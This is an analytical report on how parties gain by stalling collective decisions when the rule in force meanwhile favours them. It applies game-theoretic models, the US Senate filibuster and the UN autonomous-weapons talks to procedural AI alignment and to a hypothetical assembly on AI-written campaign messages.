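# Stalling collective decisions when the interim default favours one side

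## What stays in force while a decision is pending

Groups seldom settle contested questions immediately. A legislature holds hearings, a court hears appeals, or a board postpones an item to its next meeting. Meanwhile, the disputed activity either continues or stays forbidden. The *interim default* is the rule or behaviour in force while the decision is pending, and the *verdict* is the eventual decision. Anyone who does better under the interim default than under the verdict benefits from each week of delay and may try to prolong it.

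Suppose the owners of flats in one building disagree about letting to tourists. The building has no rule against it, so any owner may do it. The owners' association calls a meeting, postpones it to take legal advice, and then postpones it again because the lawyer is ill. Meanwhile, some owners collect rent from tourists and their neighbours put up with the noise. If the building had started with a ban, the same postponements would have cost those owners rent and given their neighbours quiet. In either case, one group gets what it wants until the association decides.

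While a question about conduct is undecided, some rule still applies to it. People may do the thing in the meantime, may not do it, or may do it on some conditions, and each of these works as a rule even if nobody wrote it down. Political scientists speak of gridlock when a legislature cannot pass new laws, but the old laws continue to apply. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that taking no action or position implicitly favours the stronger side. This is doubtful as a general law, because a ban that nobody can agree to lift may protect a small and weak group. This section needs only the weaker claim that inaction benefits some people, and that who benefits depends on the rule in place.

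The *favoured side* is the party that does better under the interim default than it expects to do under the verdict. A landlord who is sure of winning the vote loses nothing by it, so is not on the favoured side, however much rent the present arrangement brings in. *Stalling* means delaying a decision in order to keep the benefits of the interim default. It differs from *obstruction*, which is any use of procedural rights to delay or prevent a decision, whatever the motive. An owner who asks for a postponement because the accounts are incomplete is obstructing in this sense, but may be helping the association.

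A party that wants to delay a decision needs some power over the procedure. A *veto* is the power to block a decision outright. If the association can change its rules only by unanimous vote, every owner has a veto. A *delay right* is the power to slow a decision but not to block it permanently, such as a right to demand an independent survey before any vote. The filibuster in the United States Senate, which lets a minority keep a debate from ending, falls between the two because three-fifths of the senators can end the debate. A party with such a power will use it only if the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks.

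### Fair procedures as a target for AI systems

Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, which raises the question of whose values those should be. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gave an early and influential answer. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, doubted that any current moral theory captures the whole truth about morality, but his main argument does not depend on that doubt. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building powerful AI on one doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel concluded that the task is to find a fair way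 of choosing principles. He considered principles that people of many cultures already endorse, such as human rights; principles that people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society; and principles that people adopt through discussion and voting. A philosopher can reason about the hypothetical choice alone, but discussion and voting take time and may be slow or never finish.

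Later work has put the procedure at the centre of the proposal. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025), presenting work done with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, argued that the common formula of helpful, honest and harmless AI gives too little guidance and offers the wrong kind of justification to the people whom AI systems affect. On this view, AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. This report uses the term *procedural alignment target* for the aim of having an AI follow the results of a fair collective process instead of values chosen by its designers. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain the appeal of this aim by a "justificatory gap". They argue that because we do not know which constraints on AI are correct, we cannot defend them by showing that they are correct, and must instead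 justify them politically, on the grounds that the people under the constraints had a say in them.

Steingrüber and Baum are not convinced that the substitution works. It requires, among other things, that an AI's alignment can really coerce its users, that this coercion would otherwise be illegitimate, and that a democratic procedure can make it legitimate. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, raises a more practical difficulty. Agreement on a procedure may reduce conflict over who has authority, but engineers can still translate the result badly into a training objective, and outsiders may still be unable to check what the system does. LaCroix adds that people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence over the outcome in any real institution. The same people may also have more influence over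 how long the procedure takes, which can benefit even a party that expects to lose the vote.

Procedures for giving the public a say over AI are still mostly experimental. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies points in an AI system's development where the public could have a say, starting with whether a system should be built or deployed for a given use at all, and observes that a small number of people now make many of these choices centrally. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) ranks arrangements by how much power the deciding authority, often a company, has given up. At the bottom, the company makes the rules. At the first level above that, a public process gives advice. At the second, its output takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a method fixed in advance, and at the third,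 its output is binding. Binding processes start automatically, when a stated condition occurs, only from the fourth level. Below that, the company chooses when to start a process, so it can keep its own rule in force by not starting one.

However far up this scale a company goes, its systems have to act before a collective decision is reached. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that deliberation is slow because people need time to understand other views and revise their own, and that hurrying them would sacrifice the change in preferences that gives deliberation its democratic value. Ovadya and colleagues respond to the worry about slowness by arguing that investment in better methods can speed up democratic processes. That may be true, but even a fast assembly takes longer than a chatbot's reply. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) points out that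 AI systems constantly decide which outputs are acceptable. A system that receives a request on a disputed subject while the decision is pending will comply, refuse, or do something in between.

What it does will often reflect a collective choice that nobody recognised as one. Developers commonly train language models by asking hired raters which of two replies they prefer, fitting a scoring model to the answers, and then adjusting the language model towards replies with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that when raters disagree this amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a fully flexible scoring model, the standard method ranks replies exactly by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the reply to a randomly drawn alternative:

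Borda(*y*) = average, over alternatives *y′*, of P(*y* preferred to *y′*).

Suppose a system asked for a campaign message can only write it or refuse, and 60 per cent of raters prefer that it write the message. Writing then gets the higher score, so training pushes the system towards writing such messages. The raters have in effect set the interim default, although nobody asked them for a policy on elections.

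Holding a public process does not guarantee that it will settle the matter either. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic invited a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a language model. One proposal said that AI should actively correct historical injustices and systemic biases in its decisions. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley* reports that 58 per cent supported it and 27 per cent opposed it, which did not count as consensus, so the organisers left it out of the final document. They also left out a second contested statement, which 56 per cent supported and 25 per cent opposed. A model that follows the document must still handle questions of historical injustice in some way, so its other principles and the rest of its training serve as the interim default, despite the majority's support for the proposal.

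One response is to have the system act cautiously until someone with authority decides. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers detect cases in which legitimate stakeholders disagree or the facts are unclear, and pass those that remain unresolved to accountable institutions. Meanwhile the system might ask for clarification, abstain, or set out several positions. These are sensible ways to handle a doubtful request, but each is also an interim default that some people prefer and others do not. Abstaining, for example, leaves the person who asked without help, which may be what an opponent wants.

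### The example: personalised political messages

A hypothetical public assembly must decide whether AI systems may write personalised political messages for campaigns, meaning messages composed for a particular voter using information about that voter. Its members are chosen from the population by lottery, hear witnesses and deliberate. The companies that supply the AI systems have promised to follow the verdict. Ovadya and colleagues also use rules on AI persuasion as their running example, and the practice was already under way before the United States midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots, trained to sound like candidates, that hold personalised text conversations with thousands of potential voters at once and record what each voter wants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns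 were using the technology mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A Washington Post report, relayed in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found 39 congressional candidates who had disclosed payments for an OpenAI subscription, despite the limits that leading AI companies place on such uses.

Imagine two rival campaigns. The data campaign has detailed voter records but few volunteers. The volunteer campaign has thousands of people willing to knock on doors but hardly any data.

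If the interim default is to permit the messages, the data campaign gains, because it can cheaply turn its records into a separate conversation with every voter. The firms that sell the texting tools gain too. If the default is to refuse, the volunteer campaign keeps the advantage its door-knockers give it, and any campaign that can afford human writers also benefits. Refusal can also harm people outside the contest. Fisher and colleagues warn that it can keep information from those who need it, such as members of a minority who want to know their rights, and that refusing only one side's requests makes a system biased.

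The third possibility is to permit campaign messages within limits. The system might draft a message for a whole district but decline to use an individual's data, and it might label everything it writes. This may be a fair compromise, but it still affects the campaigns differently. The data campaign saves on writing but loses most of the value of its records, while the volunteer campaign can now get leaflets drafted for almost nothing. Fisher and colleagues argue that a moderate position is itself political. The wording of replies can also favour one side. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected 208,152 ratings of AI responses from 7,434 participants and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. A developer could correct that lean entirely and still have a rule on campaign messages that suits one campaign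 better than the other.

Which campaign is the favoured side depends on the default and on what people expect the assembly to decide. If the default permits messages within limits, the volunteer campaign has something to gain from delay when people expect the assembly to lift the limits, and the data campaign does when they expect a complete ban. Neither gains by waiting if the assembly is likely to confirm the limits, even though the companies would be running the same system in all three cases.

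An approaching election makes the timing of a decision much more important. Suppose the interim default permits the messages, polling day is ten weeks away, and the assembly is due to report in four weeks, probably with a ban. If it reports on time, the data campaign loses its personalised messages for the last six weeks, when many voters are making up their minds. If the campaign can delay the report by six weeks, perhaps by demanding more witnesses and then challenging their evidence, it can use the messages until polling day. The ban would then first apply to the next election, and it could not undo the effect of messages on votes already cast. For this election, the delay is therefore as useful to the data campaign as a verdict in its favour. If the default were refusal, the volunteer campaign would have the same reason to delay a permissive verdict.

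All this assumes that the messages work. Some people in the political texting industry told NPR that such texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve. If they are right, the data campaign has little to gain. But a campaign acts on what it believes before the votes are in, and one that has paid for the technology presumably expects it to help. So for any rule that an AI company sets while the public decides, one can ask whether the default gives someone a reason to keep the assembly from deciding.

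## When stalling pays

Stalling benefits the favoured side only if it gains more from the interim default than it loses by causing the delay. We can express this condition algebraically using the hypothetical assembly on personalised campaign messages. *Supporters*, including the data campaign, want AI systems to write the messages. *Opponents*, including the volunteer campaign, want the systems to refuse. Suppose that getting its way is worth 100 a month to either side, and that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

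### The stalling condition

Under the interim default, supporters receive *s* of the 100 each month and opponents receive the rest, 100 − *s*. The share *s* is 100 if the default permits all the messages, 0 if it refuses them all, and somewhere between if it permits them within limits. Let *p* be the chance that the verdict favours the supporters. Before the verdict, supporters expect 100*p* from each month that it will govern, and opponents expect 100 − 100*p*. Let *c* be what the side that stalls loses per month of stalling, in lawyers' fees, staff time and reputation.

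Putting off the verdict by a month replaces a month under the verdict with a month under the default. Supporters then receive *s* where they would have expected 100*p*, and they pay *c* for the exchange. They gain by stalling if

*s* − 100*p* > *c*.

Opponents receive 100 − *s* where they would have expected 100 − 100*p*. The difference is 100*p* − *s*, so they gain by stalling if

100*p* − *s* > *c*.

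Nobody stalls if the gap between *s* and 100*p* is at most *c*. The same holds if everyone expects a compromise verdict, where 100*p* is the supporters' share of it.

Suppose the assembly has a 40% chance of allowing the messages (*p* = 0.4) and *c* = 20. A default that permits the messages gives supporters 100 a month, against the 40 they would expect from a decision. Subtracting *c* leaves them 40 better off for each month of delay. A default of refusal gives opponents 100 against an expected 60, so they gain 20 a month by stalling. Neither side gains by stalling if the default gives supporters between 20 and 60 a month.

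A default halfway between the two positions is safe from stalling only when the verdict is in real doubt, as it is with *p* = 0.4. If witnesses persuade most of the assembly that the messages are harmful and *p* falls to 0.1, supporters expect only 10 a month from the verdict, so it is worth stalling to keep a halfway default that gives them 50. The table shows what each side gains or loses from one month's delay, net of *c*.

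| Interim default | Supporters, *p* = 0.4 | Opponents, *p* = 0.4 | Supporters, *p* = 0.1 | Opponents, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit (*s* = 100) | +40 | −80 | +70 | −110 |
| Halfway (*s* = 50) | −10 | −30 | +20 | −60 |
| Refuse (*s* = 0) | −60 | +20 | −30 | −10 |

When *p* = 0.1, nobody gains by stalling even if the default is complete refusal, because opponents are already so confident of a ban that waiting would gain them little. To avoid rewarding stalling, the default has to be close to the expected verdict, whatever that is, and the expected verdict can change while the assembly is still hearing evidence.

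The range of safe defaults also depends on the stakes. In the last weeks before an election, a month of messages might be worth 300 instead of 100, while a lawyer's fees stay the same. With *p* = 0.4, supporters then expect 120 a month from the verdict, and neither side has a reason to stall only if the default is worth between 100 and 140 to supporters, or a third to just under half of the total. The halfway default is now worth 150, so it is no longer safe.

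If both sides agree about *p*, they cannot both want delay, since one side's gap is the negative of the other's. They can both want it only if they disagree. Suppose the default is halfway, supporters put their chance of winning at 0.2, and opponents put the supporters' chance at 0.8. Each side then expects to do 30 a month worse under the verdict than under the default, so each will give up 20 to postpone the verdict. Two pessimistic sides can keep a question open for a long time, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances.

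The condition identifies who wants delay, but not who can cause it. Most formal models of legislative bargaining assume that failing to agree is bad for everyone, as when legislators are dividing money that none of them receives until they settle. Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, drop this assumption and let some members like the existing policy. In each period of their model, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal and all members vote. If enough accept, the proposal becomes permanent; otherwise the existing policy applies for another period and the process repeats. Under a unanimity rule, the existing policy stays in force whenever no alternative would be better for some members and worse for none. Under majority rule, delay almost never occurs when there are several issues and members dislike risk. With a single issue, the existing policy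 survives if it is the one the median member likes best.

A unanimity rule would preserve any default in the messages dispute, because every gain to one side is a loss to the other. Majority rule would not guarantee this, so a favoured side in the minority would need some other power over the procedure. Banks and Duggan assume that members know each other's preferences and that an adopted policy is final, so their result does not cover lasting defaults, where each agreement becomes the starting point for the next dispute.

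### When interim use changes the verdict

So far we have assumed that *p* stays the same however long the default lasts. But a campaign that has used the messages for a year will have bought software and trained staff, and an assembly that reports after that year has to consider the cost of undoing these changes. *Entrenchment* is the process by which interim use of a practice makes a verdict in its favour more likely.

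Suppose each month of use raises *p* by one percentage point, and the verdict will still govern 24 months after a month's delay. One point of probability is worth 1 in each of those months, so the delay brings supporters a further 24, and they stall if

*s* − 100*p* + 24 > *c*.

Suppose again that *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 20, and that the default, *s* = 40, equals the expected verdict. Neither side has a reason to stall without entrenchment. With entrenchment, supporters gain 24 from a month's delay and lose 20 by stalling, so they stall. The highest default at which they do not stall falls from 60 to 36.

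If the verdict expires on a fixed date, each further month of delay gains supporters less. After one month *p* is 0.41, so supporters give up slightly more by waiting, and the improved odds apply for one month less. The second month of delay gains them 22 and the third only 20, which no longer exceeds the cost. Entrenchment at this rate therefore produces a short delay when the default is otherwise neutral. When the default already favours supporters, entrenchment adds to their existing reason to delay.

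Trade policy offers some evidence that people come to defend arrangements they once opposed. In South Korea and Taiwan in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened the economy to trade against the wishes of business. Business then became the firmest defender of the new policy, as Fernandez and Rodrik recount in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). A later comment with the same title (2004) uses their model to argue that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards, and that these people will vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it had they known beforehand how it would affect them.

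However, these governments presented their reforms as policy, whereas an interim default is openly provisional. Fernandez and Rodrik show that people may refuse to pay the costs of adjusting to a change they expect voters to reverse. A campaign that foresees a ban next spring may rent the software by the month and hire nobody, which leaves little to entrench. Interim use can also turn people against a practice. If a scandal about false messages is likely enough that each month of use lowers *p* by a point on average, supporters lose 24 from delay instead of gaining 24, and they stall only if the default gives them more than 84.

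### Settling before the verdict

The two campaigns could agree on a rule themselves, without waiting for the assembly, and ask the companies to adopt it. What each campaign can demand depends on what happens if the talks fail, known in bargaining theory as the *disagreement point*.

The standard account comes from the mathematician John Nash, who asked in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) what agreement two rational people would reach if they had equal bargaining skill and knew each other's preferences. He required that no other agreement be better for both, that people in identical positions get identical results, and that removing options they would not have chosen leave the agreement unchanged. The only rule that meets these conditions, however each person's preferences are scaled, is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point (what each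 gets without an agreement). If they are dividing money and each values every extra dollar equally, both gain the same amount from agreeing.

Suppose the campaigns are dividing 100 a month, and that without an agreement supporters would get 60 and opponents 10. If supporters take *x*, their gain is *x* − 60 and the opponents' gain is 90 − *x*. The product

(*x* − 60)(90 − *x*)

is largest at *x* = 75, so supporters get 75 and opponents 25. Agreement saves the 30 that the parties would otherwise waste, and each receives half of it on top of what it had.

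If the default gives supporters 75 and opponents 25, and keeping the dispute open lowers each side's payoff by 15, the disagreement payoffs are 60 and 10. The settlement therefore produces the same division as the default but avoids the loss from continuing the dispute. If the default is reversed, supporters get 25 and opponents 75 in the settlement.

The default has this influence only if failed talks would leave it in force. If the assembly is certain to report promptly, failed talks lead to the verdict instead, which with *p* = 0.4 gives supporters an expected 40 and opponents 60. After the same deduction of 15 from each, the settlement is 40 and 60. Supporters who could hold up the assembly indefinitely can ask for 75 instead of 40, and opponents who believe they can do this are better off accepting at once. A favourable default thus improves the terms of a settlement even when nobody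 delays, so a prompt agreement does not prove that the default was neutral.

Real negotiators are less well informed than Nash's and may respond less sharply to the disagreement point. But his conditions are not the only support for his solution. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reviews models in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejection carries a small risk that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's. The rule also has some intuitive appeal. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people which of three health-care proposals was the best compromise between three groups. When one proposal had the largest total benefit and another had the largest product of benefits, participants strongly preferred the second. But every group in that experiment started from the same baseline,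 and participants might well have objected to a 75 to 25 split that was unequal because of the default.

A party can also try to make the disagreement point worse for the other side. Nash extended his theory to such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), and Treutlein gives an example. Two players each get 3 if they do not cooperate, and bargaining from there would bring them 4 each. One of them can instead commit to an action that, if they reach no deal, lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 6. The disagreement payoffs become 2 for the threatener and −3 for the victim, and Nash's solution then gives them 4.75 and 2.5. The victim ends up with less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

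In the messages dispute, the data campaign might threaten to send far more messages than it finds profitable unless its rival settles. Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. They require a party to commit to something it would not want to do when the time came, and a rational opponent may have good reason not to give in to coercion. A favoured side seldom needs such a threat, because it would choose to carry on under the default anyway.

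### Delay with other causes

Plenty of decisions are late although nobody prefers the interim default. Governments, for example, run deficits for years after everyone has accepted that the deficits must end. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain this as a *war of attrition*, a contest that is costly for as long as it lasts and that a party loses by giving up first. In their model two groups agree that taxes must rise. Until they settle who will pay, the government covers part of the gap by inflation or other harmful means, and both groups suffer. Whichever concedes takes on more than half of the new taxes. Each knows how badly the waiting hurts itself but can only guess how badly it hurts the other, so each holds out for a while in the hope that its rival will crack. A group concedes when

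(chance that the rival concedes in the next moment) × (gain from winning instead of losing) = cost of waiting another moment.

The groups that suffer most from delay give up first. So the longer neither side concedes, the more delay each expects the other to tolerate, until one decides that waiting longer is pointless.

French politics after the First World War fits this description closely. In the autumn of 1922 the finance minister proposed raising income tax by a fifth across the board. The Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes and the Socialists wanted a levy on capital, so both opposed the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and money left the country. Raymond Poincaré ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had put forward in 1924, after two more years of waiting had worn down the resistance.

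Alesina and Drazen's model and the stalling condition both predict less delay when waiting costs more, but they differ on the other remedies. In the war of attrition, sharing the burden equally ends the delay at once, because neither side can then gain by outlasting the other. Full information also ends it, since a group that everyone knows to be weaker has no reason to hold out. The data campaign, however, would delay the assembly even if everybody knew the campaign's costs and prospects exactly. If the interim default changes from permission to refusal, the other campaign becomes the one that wants to stall, whereas in a war of attrition both sides wait under the same default and both want it to end.

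Alesina and Drazen assume for most of their analysis that every group would rather concede than wait forever. Without that assumption, a group that prefers the interim arrangement to what it would get by conceding never concedes, and its behaviour is hard to distinguish from stalling. They suggest that something like this happened in France in the 1930s, when budget deficits came without high inflation and the deadlock lasted until the Second World War.

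Evidence from many countries does not clearly distinguish the mechanisms either. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) draws on the war of attrition model and finds that governments are more likely to reduce large deficits and inflation during crises, when newly in office, when they hold a large majority, and when the executive faces fewer constraints. The crisis result fits the model, because crises make waiting more harmful. But strong governments with few constraints would also act sooner if the earlier delay had come from a side that the default favoured and that had the power to block change.

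Fernandez and Rodrik describe a third mechanism, in which nobody obstructs anything and a majority simply votes no. Imagine 100 voters and a reform that will bring 60 of them a gain of 0.2 each and cost the other 40 the same amount. Forty of the winners know who they are. The other 60 voters know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects an average loss of

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 ≈ −0.067,

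and all 60 vote against. The reform fails although most people would have been glad of it. Uncertainty can equally lead a majority to adopt a reform that turns out badly, but then people discover how they have fared and can repeal it. Rejection teaches nobody anything, so the next vote goes the same way. On this account the trade reforms in Korea, Chile and Turkey became popular because governments imposed them and people found out who had gained. Alesina and Drazen regard this explanation as different from theirs but compatible with it.

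Delay can even benefit both parties. Yao's *Brook no compromise* (2024) models two factions that both dislike the existing policy but want different replacements. Neither knows whether the other would settle for its second choice. A faction willing to compromise may wait before issuing an ultimatum, because a stubborn partner would reject it and the old policy would stay in place. In 2017 Republican leaders in the House of Representatives brought a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act to the floor, expecting their party's Freedom Caucus to support it. The caucus wanted a more radical repeal and withheld its votes, and the Act survived. In Yao's model, somewhat longer delays prevent such mistakes, so shortening delays could do harm.

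If the assembly on campaign messages is six months late, these differences can help identify the cause. Stalling is the most likely explanation if the data campaign has requested most of the postponements while the messages remain permitted, particularly if it wanted a quick decision when they were forbidden. If both campaigns want a rule quickly but each expects the other to pay for labelling and checking the messages, splitting the bill equally should end the delay. If the assembly's members cannot tell which voters would benefit, a trial in a few districts would show them. The data campaign may well be the one to propose that trial, since the messages stay permitted everywhere until the results come in.

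## The right to delay, and when its use is obstruction

A favoured side that wants to stall needs a veto or a right to delay. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay legislation but not veto it. Shortly before an election, a right to delay can be as useful as a veto, as it was for the data campaign with its six-week delay. At other times it usually seems much weaker, because the decision is still made eventually.

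### The filibuster in the United States Senate

Senators who have the floor may usually speak for as long as they wish, and no motion allows a simple majority to stop the debate and pass a bill. A *filibuster* is any use of this freedom, or of other delaying tactics, to keep a measure from coming to a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, the procedure for ending a filibuster, called *cloture*, begins when sixteen senators present a motion to close the debate. The Senate normally votes on the motion after a full day of session, and three-fifths of all senators, usually 60, must support it for it to pass. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours before the Senate votes on the matter itself. Senators can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

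Forty-one senators can therefore in effect veto most legislation by withholding their votes. A smaller group can only delay it, though the delay can be long. In 2009 and 2010 the Democrats at times had the 60 votes they needed for cloture, but Republicans still kept the Senate in session for over a month on the Affordable Care Act. They made the majority go through cloture at nearly every opportunity, then used all 30 hours allowed after each successful vote.

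Senate rules let a majority reject a bill faster than it can pass one. A simple majority can vote at almost any point to "table" a bill, which kills it and ends the debate, but has no comparable way to cut debate short and pass it. This gives an advantage to whoever prefers existing law.

Filibustering used to take stamina. Strom Thurmond spoke for more than 24 hours against the Civil Rights Act of 1957, which passed anyway. Since the 1970s, the Senate has been able to set a filibustered bill aside and take up other business, so opponents seldom have to hold the floor. In *How filibustering and strategic parties contribute to gridlock*, the political scientist Gregory Koger attributes most of the change to senators' time becoming more valuable. Once long debates took more time than anyone could spare, senators preferred to give in to the threat of a filibuster. Koger now counts filibustering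 as a fourth veto in American lawmaking, alongside those of the President, the House and the Senate.

### How slowing some bills changes which ones pass

Suppose the majority has its 60 votes, so the minority can only waste time. *Limited Obstruction* (Fong and Krehbiel 2018) models this situation. An *agenda setter* chooses which bills to bring forward and can pass any of them, given enough time. An *obstructer* cannot block a bill but can make it take two periods to pass instead of one. The session lasts two periods, and the obstructer announces in advance which bills it will delay. Existing law stays in force where no bill passes.

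In one of their examples there are three bills, and the obstructer dislikes them all:

| Bill | Value to the agenda setter | Value to the obstructer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −5 |
| B | 5 | −3 |
| C | 3 | −1 |

If nobody could delay anything, the agenda setter would pass bills A and B and gain 11, and the obstructer would lose 8. If the obstructer delays every bill, only one can pass. The agenda setter chooses A, and the obstructer loses 5. But the obstructer does better by delaying only A. The agenda setter must then choose between A alone, worth 6, and B and C together, worth 8. It chooses B and C, so the obstructer loses only 4 and keeps the bill it dislikes most from passing, even though it has no power to stop any bill outright.

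The trick requires a pair of bills that both players prefer to the agenda setter's favourite:

setter's value of the pair ≥ setter's value of its favourite bill alone

obstructer's value of the pair > obstructer's value of that favourite bill.

If several pairs qualify, the obstructer lets through the pair it likes best and delays everything else. If none qualifies, it delays every bill, and the agenda setter spends the whole session on its favourite. This happens when each bill harms the obstructer exactly as much as it helps the agenda setter, as in the dispute over campaign messages, taken alone. But if the assembly also had to consider fake videos and voter databases, and had time for only some of these questions, a campaign with a delay right could influence which ones the assembly settled.

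Fong and Krehbiel assume that the obstructer keeps its word, and the deal in the example depends on this. Suppose the agenda setter passes B first. One period remains, so any bill that the obstructer delays will now fail. If the obstructer breaks its promise and delays C, it loses 3 instead of 4. An agenda setter who expects this will pass A and ignore the offer. In an appendix, Fong and Krehbiel describe ways an obstructer can make its commitments credible. The example also shows how a right to delay becomes a veto near the end of a session, when a delayed bill has no time left to pass.

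They developed the model to explain why senators barely delay some bills they vote against, yet filibuster others that later pass with almost no opposition. After winning the House in November 2010, Republicans could have used delay to run out the last weeks of the old Congress. Instead they let the Democrats repeal the ban on openly gay people serving in the armed forces and ratify the New START arms treaty, although most Republicans voted against both. Earlier in the same Congress, they had filibustered several bills that eventually passed almost unopposed.

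In Fong and Krehbiel's account, bill A was the DISCLOSE Act, a campaign finance measure that had fallen one vote short of cloture and that Republicans feared the Democrats would revive. Bills B and C were the repeal and the treaty. Letting them pass quickly gave the Democrats a better use for their remaining weeks than another attempt at the DISCLOSE Act. Fong and Krehbiel chose the numbers to illustrate this, so the fit does not test the model. The example does show that looking at one bill at a time can mislead, because a party may let a bill through when it fears another one more.

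The other puzzle is why the Senate keeps such slow rules. A group of 60 senators who can pass any bill would seem to have every reason to require 60 votes and drop the waiting. Fong and Krehbiel answer with an example in which the agenda setter needs the vote of a moderate:

| Bill | Agenda setter | Moderate | Obstructer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | 5 | 5 | −6 |
| Emissions trading | 4 | 1 | −3 |
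| Middle-class tax cut | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Under fast rules, the agenda setter passes its two favourites, health care and emissions trading. The moderate gains 6 and the obstructer loses 9. Under slow rules, the obstructer delays emissions trading but not the tax cut, so health care and the tax cut pass. The moderate gains 8 and the obstructer loses 4. The agenda setter would gain 9 under fast rules and only 7 under slow ones, but it needs support from one of the other two to change the rules, and neither will help. The moderate never has to delay anything itself because the obstructer is willing to do it.

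Koger instead argues that members of a majority protect the filibuster to avoid casting the deciding vote on bills their party is pressing them to support. In 2017 Republicans brought health and tax bills to the floor under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Some of their senators then had to vote for bills they had publicly denounced or against bills they had promised to support.

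The same question has returned for the Democrats. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 seats from January 2027, enough to override the Senate's rules but too few for cloture, and that they are divided over reform. They could be divided because moderates benefit from slow rules, or because some senators expect to be in the minority again. Fong and Krehbiel doubt that anyone can test their model directly, because a researcher would have to know every bill that could have passed given enough time, and what each was worth to each senator. The model therefore shows that a right merely to delay can change what a legislature does, but not how often this happens.

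Obstruction by delay may well happen outside legislatures too. Political appointees in American federal agencies usually leave within a few years, while career officials stay and know how long each task will take. An official who dislikes an appointee's project cannot forbid it but can delay it until the appointee leaves. Appointees therefore have good reason to find out early which of their plans the officials will help with.

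### A veto for every state: the talks on autonomous weapons

In Fong and Krehbiel's model, each additional obstructer must also accept the package, so fewer packages are possible. Decision by consensus goes much further by giving every member a veto. The World Trade Organization appoints appeal judges by consensus, and the same rule applies in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control.

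The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. These states agree that the general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but hardly any binding international standards deal with such weapons specifically (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The interim default therefore allows a state to develop them as long as it respects the general law.

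After thirteen years of discussion, the member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for a five-day conference that was supposed to move them on to a treaty. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The first dispute was over procedure. Before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, which could take a day or more from substantive debate. Russia's procedural objections did force the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

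*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night of the talks, though Magnus Løvold is not a neutral observer, since he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. According to Løvold, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but its supporters gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. By two in the morning the text no longer promised a treaty, but it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The states agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, and left open whether it would be binding.

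The supporters' concessions make sense because, without an agreement, the existing situation would have continued, with no plan to draft anything. A state content with that situation could hold out longer than one that wanted to change it, much as a favourable disagreement point improves a party's terms in Nash's theory. The veto has limits. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the convention, where no single government could stop a treaty. Such a treaty would not bind the states that stayed out, which could well include those that make the weapons.

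States with autonomous weapons technology gain most from the absence of specific rules. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes them as reluctant to accept a binding agreement, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop such weapons. Delay may also make later regulation harder through entrenchment. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups fear that the weapons will become too common to regulate easily.

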